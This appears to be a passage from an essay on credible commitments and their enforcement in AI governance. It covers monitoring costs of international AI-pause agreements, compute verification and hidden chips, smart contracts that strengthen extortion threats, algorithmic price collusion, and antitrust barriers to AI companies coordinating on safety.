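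A large enough deposit could even prevent the war against a rising rival. In the earlier example, B accepted 30 this year but could expect 60 from a war next year. If attacking meant losing a deposit worth more than 30, B would keep its promise. This works only if B can't seize the deposit once B has become strong.

### Who enforces a deal between the strongest?

No court or escrow service can force the most powerful states to keep an agreement, so these states have to watch each other and threaten to resume competing if another cheats. As in a repeated game, the threat deters cheating only if the victim can still respond. It therefore can't deter a surprise attack that would destroy the victim.

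In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival states that agree to pause AI development. Either could secretly resume and try to gain a decisive advantage before the other responds. The agreement can hold only as long as the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either state gains from the pause.

In Gan's main example, one state starts six months behind the other. It would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because it learns less from the leader's advances as the gap closes. But both states keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so a secret advance takes less and less time. After 24 months of the pause, catching up would take only 5.74 months. The states need more monitoring as this time shrinks, and after 18.9 months of the pause, the burden of monitoring outweighs the pause's benefit to at least one of them.

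If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. A race is also an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the exact dates mean little, but the example shows how an agreement can become unstable even if nobody breaks it.

Better technology could make monitoring cheaper, but states don't have to wait for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal methods aren't yet feasible, but that inspectors inside data centres can often do the same job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster of computers and the outside world, instead of monitoring every chip. This would provide evidence of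 how a state uses its declared computers but wouldn't reveal hidden ones.

Hidden computers may be the hardest part of monitoring an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals and concludes that inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones if dangerous AI came to need fewer chips, but that finding chips a state had already hidden would become unmanageable first. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites may miss facilities that use less than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

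Most of this research concerns limits on building powerful AI. A promise about how an AI will bargain could be harder to verify, because a developer might be able to change its AI's behaviour with a little retraining in a data centre that inspectors already know about. Counting chips wouldn't reveal the change, so inspectors would have to examine the AI itself and confirm that it is the one in use.

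### Enforcement helps extortionists too

Smart contracts can also make threats credible, because they make it easy to put up the kind of forfeit that Ellsberg described. Suppose the hospital's extortionist puts $50,000 into a contract that returns the money only if the hospital pays or its computers fail. If the hospital refuses, the extortionist now loses $10,000 by attacking and $50,000 by backing down, so the hospital has much more reason to believe the threat.

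Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims would be more willing to pay a hacker who could guarantee to restore the files.

A court could refuse to enforce the extortionist's contract, but it would first have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. A smart contract would return the deposit without making that distinction. Chan and colleagues leave open which commitments between agents the law should enforce.

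Hammond and colleagues suggest relying more on reputation and shared norms. An extortionist can build a reputation for carrying out threats only if it accepts the losses from carrying them out and then escapes punishment. Reputation therefore favours honest agents over extortionists, though less so when an extortionist loses little by attacking and nobody is strong enough to punish it.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

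The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma leave out everyone who isn't playing. For two petrol stations, cooperation can mean keeping prices high. Many German stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. According to a study cited by Hammond et al., this raised profit margins by 9% in markets with more than one seller and by 28% in markets with only two. The algorithms had apparently learned to avoid competing without any contract between the stations. A contract or mediator could make such collusion more stable. Tewolde et al. and Chan et al. both warn that cooperation between agents can harm outsiders.

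Antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from colluding, may also stop developers from making agreements that would reduce conflict. Torges left open what effect it would have, and a court may now have to consider the question. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development when three of their leaders publicly endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers object to a joint slowdown, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down on its own.

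Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She asks whether Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis could agree on a pause and work out how to police it if they wanted to. They may be able to, but they can't give themselves legal permission. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. It quotes a leading developer as saying that it expects to slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably do the same. This is close to a conditional commitment, but it does little unless the rivals can discuss verification without legal risk.

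Amodei has said it would help if the US government mediated such talks or at least enabled them. OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A government that approved a common bargaining standard for AIs would also have to check how it affected everyone else, since a rule that stops two companies' AIs from fighting over customers could also stop them from competing on price.
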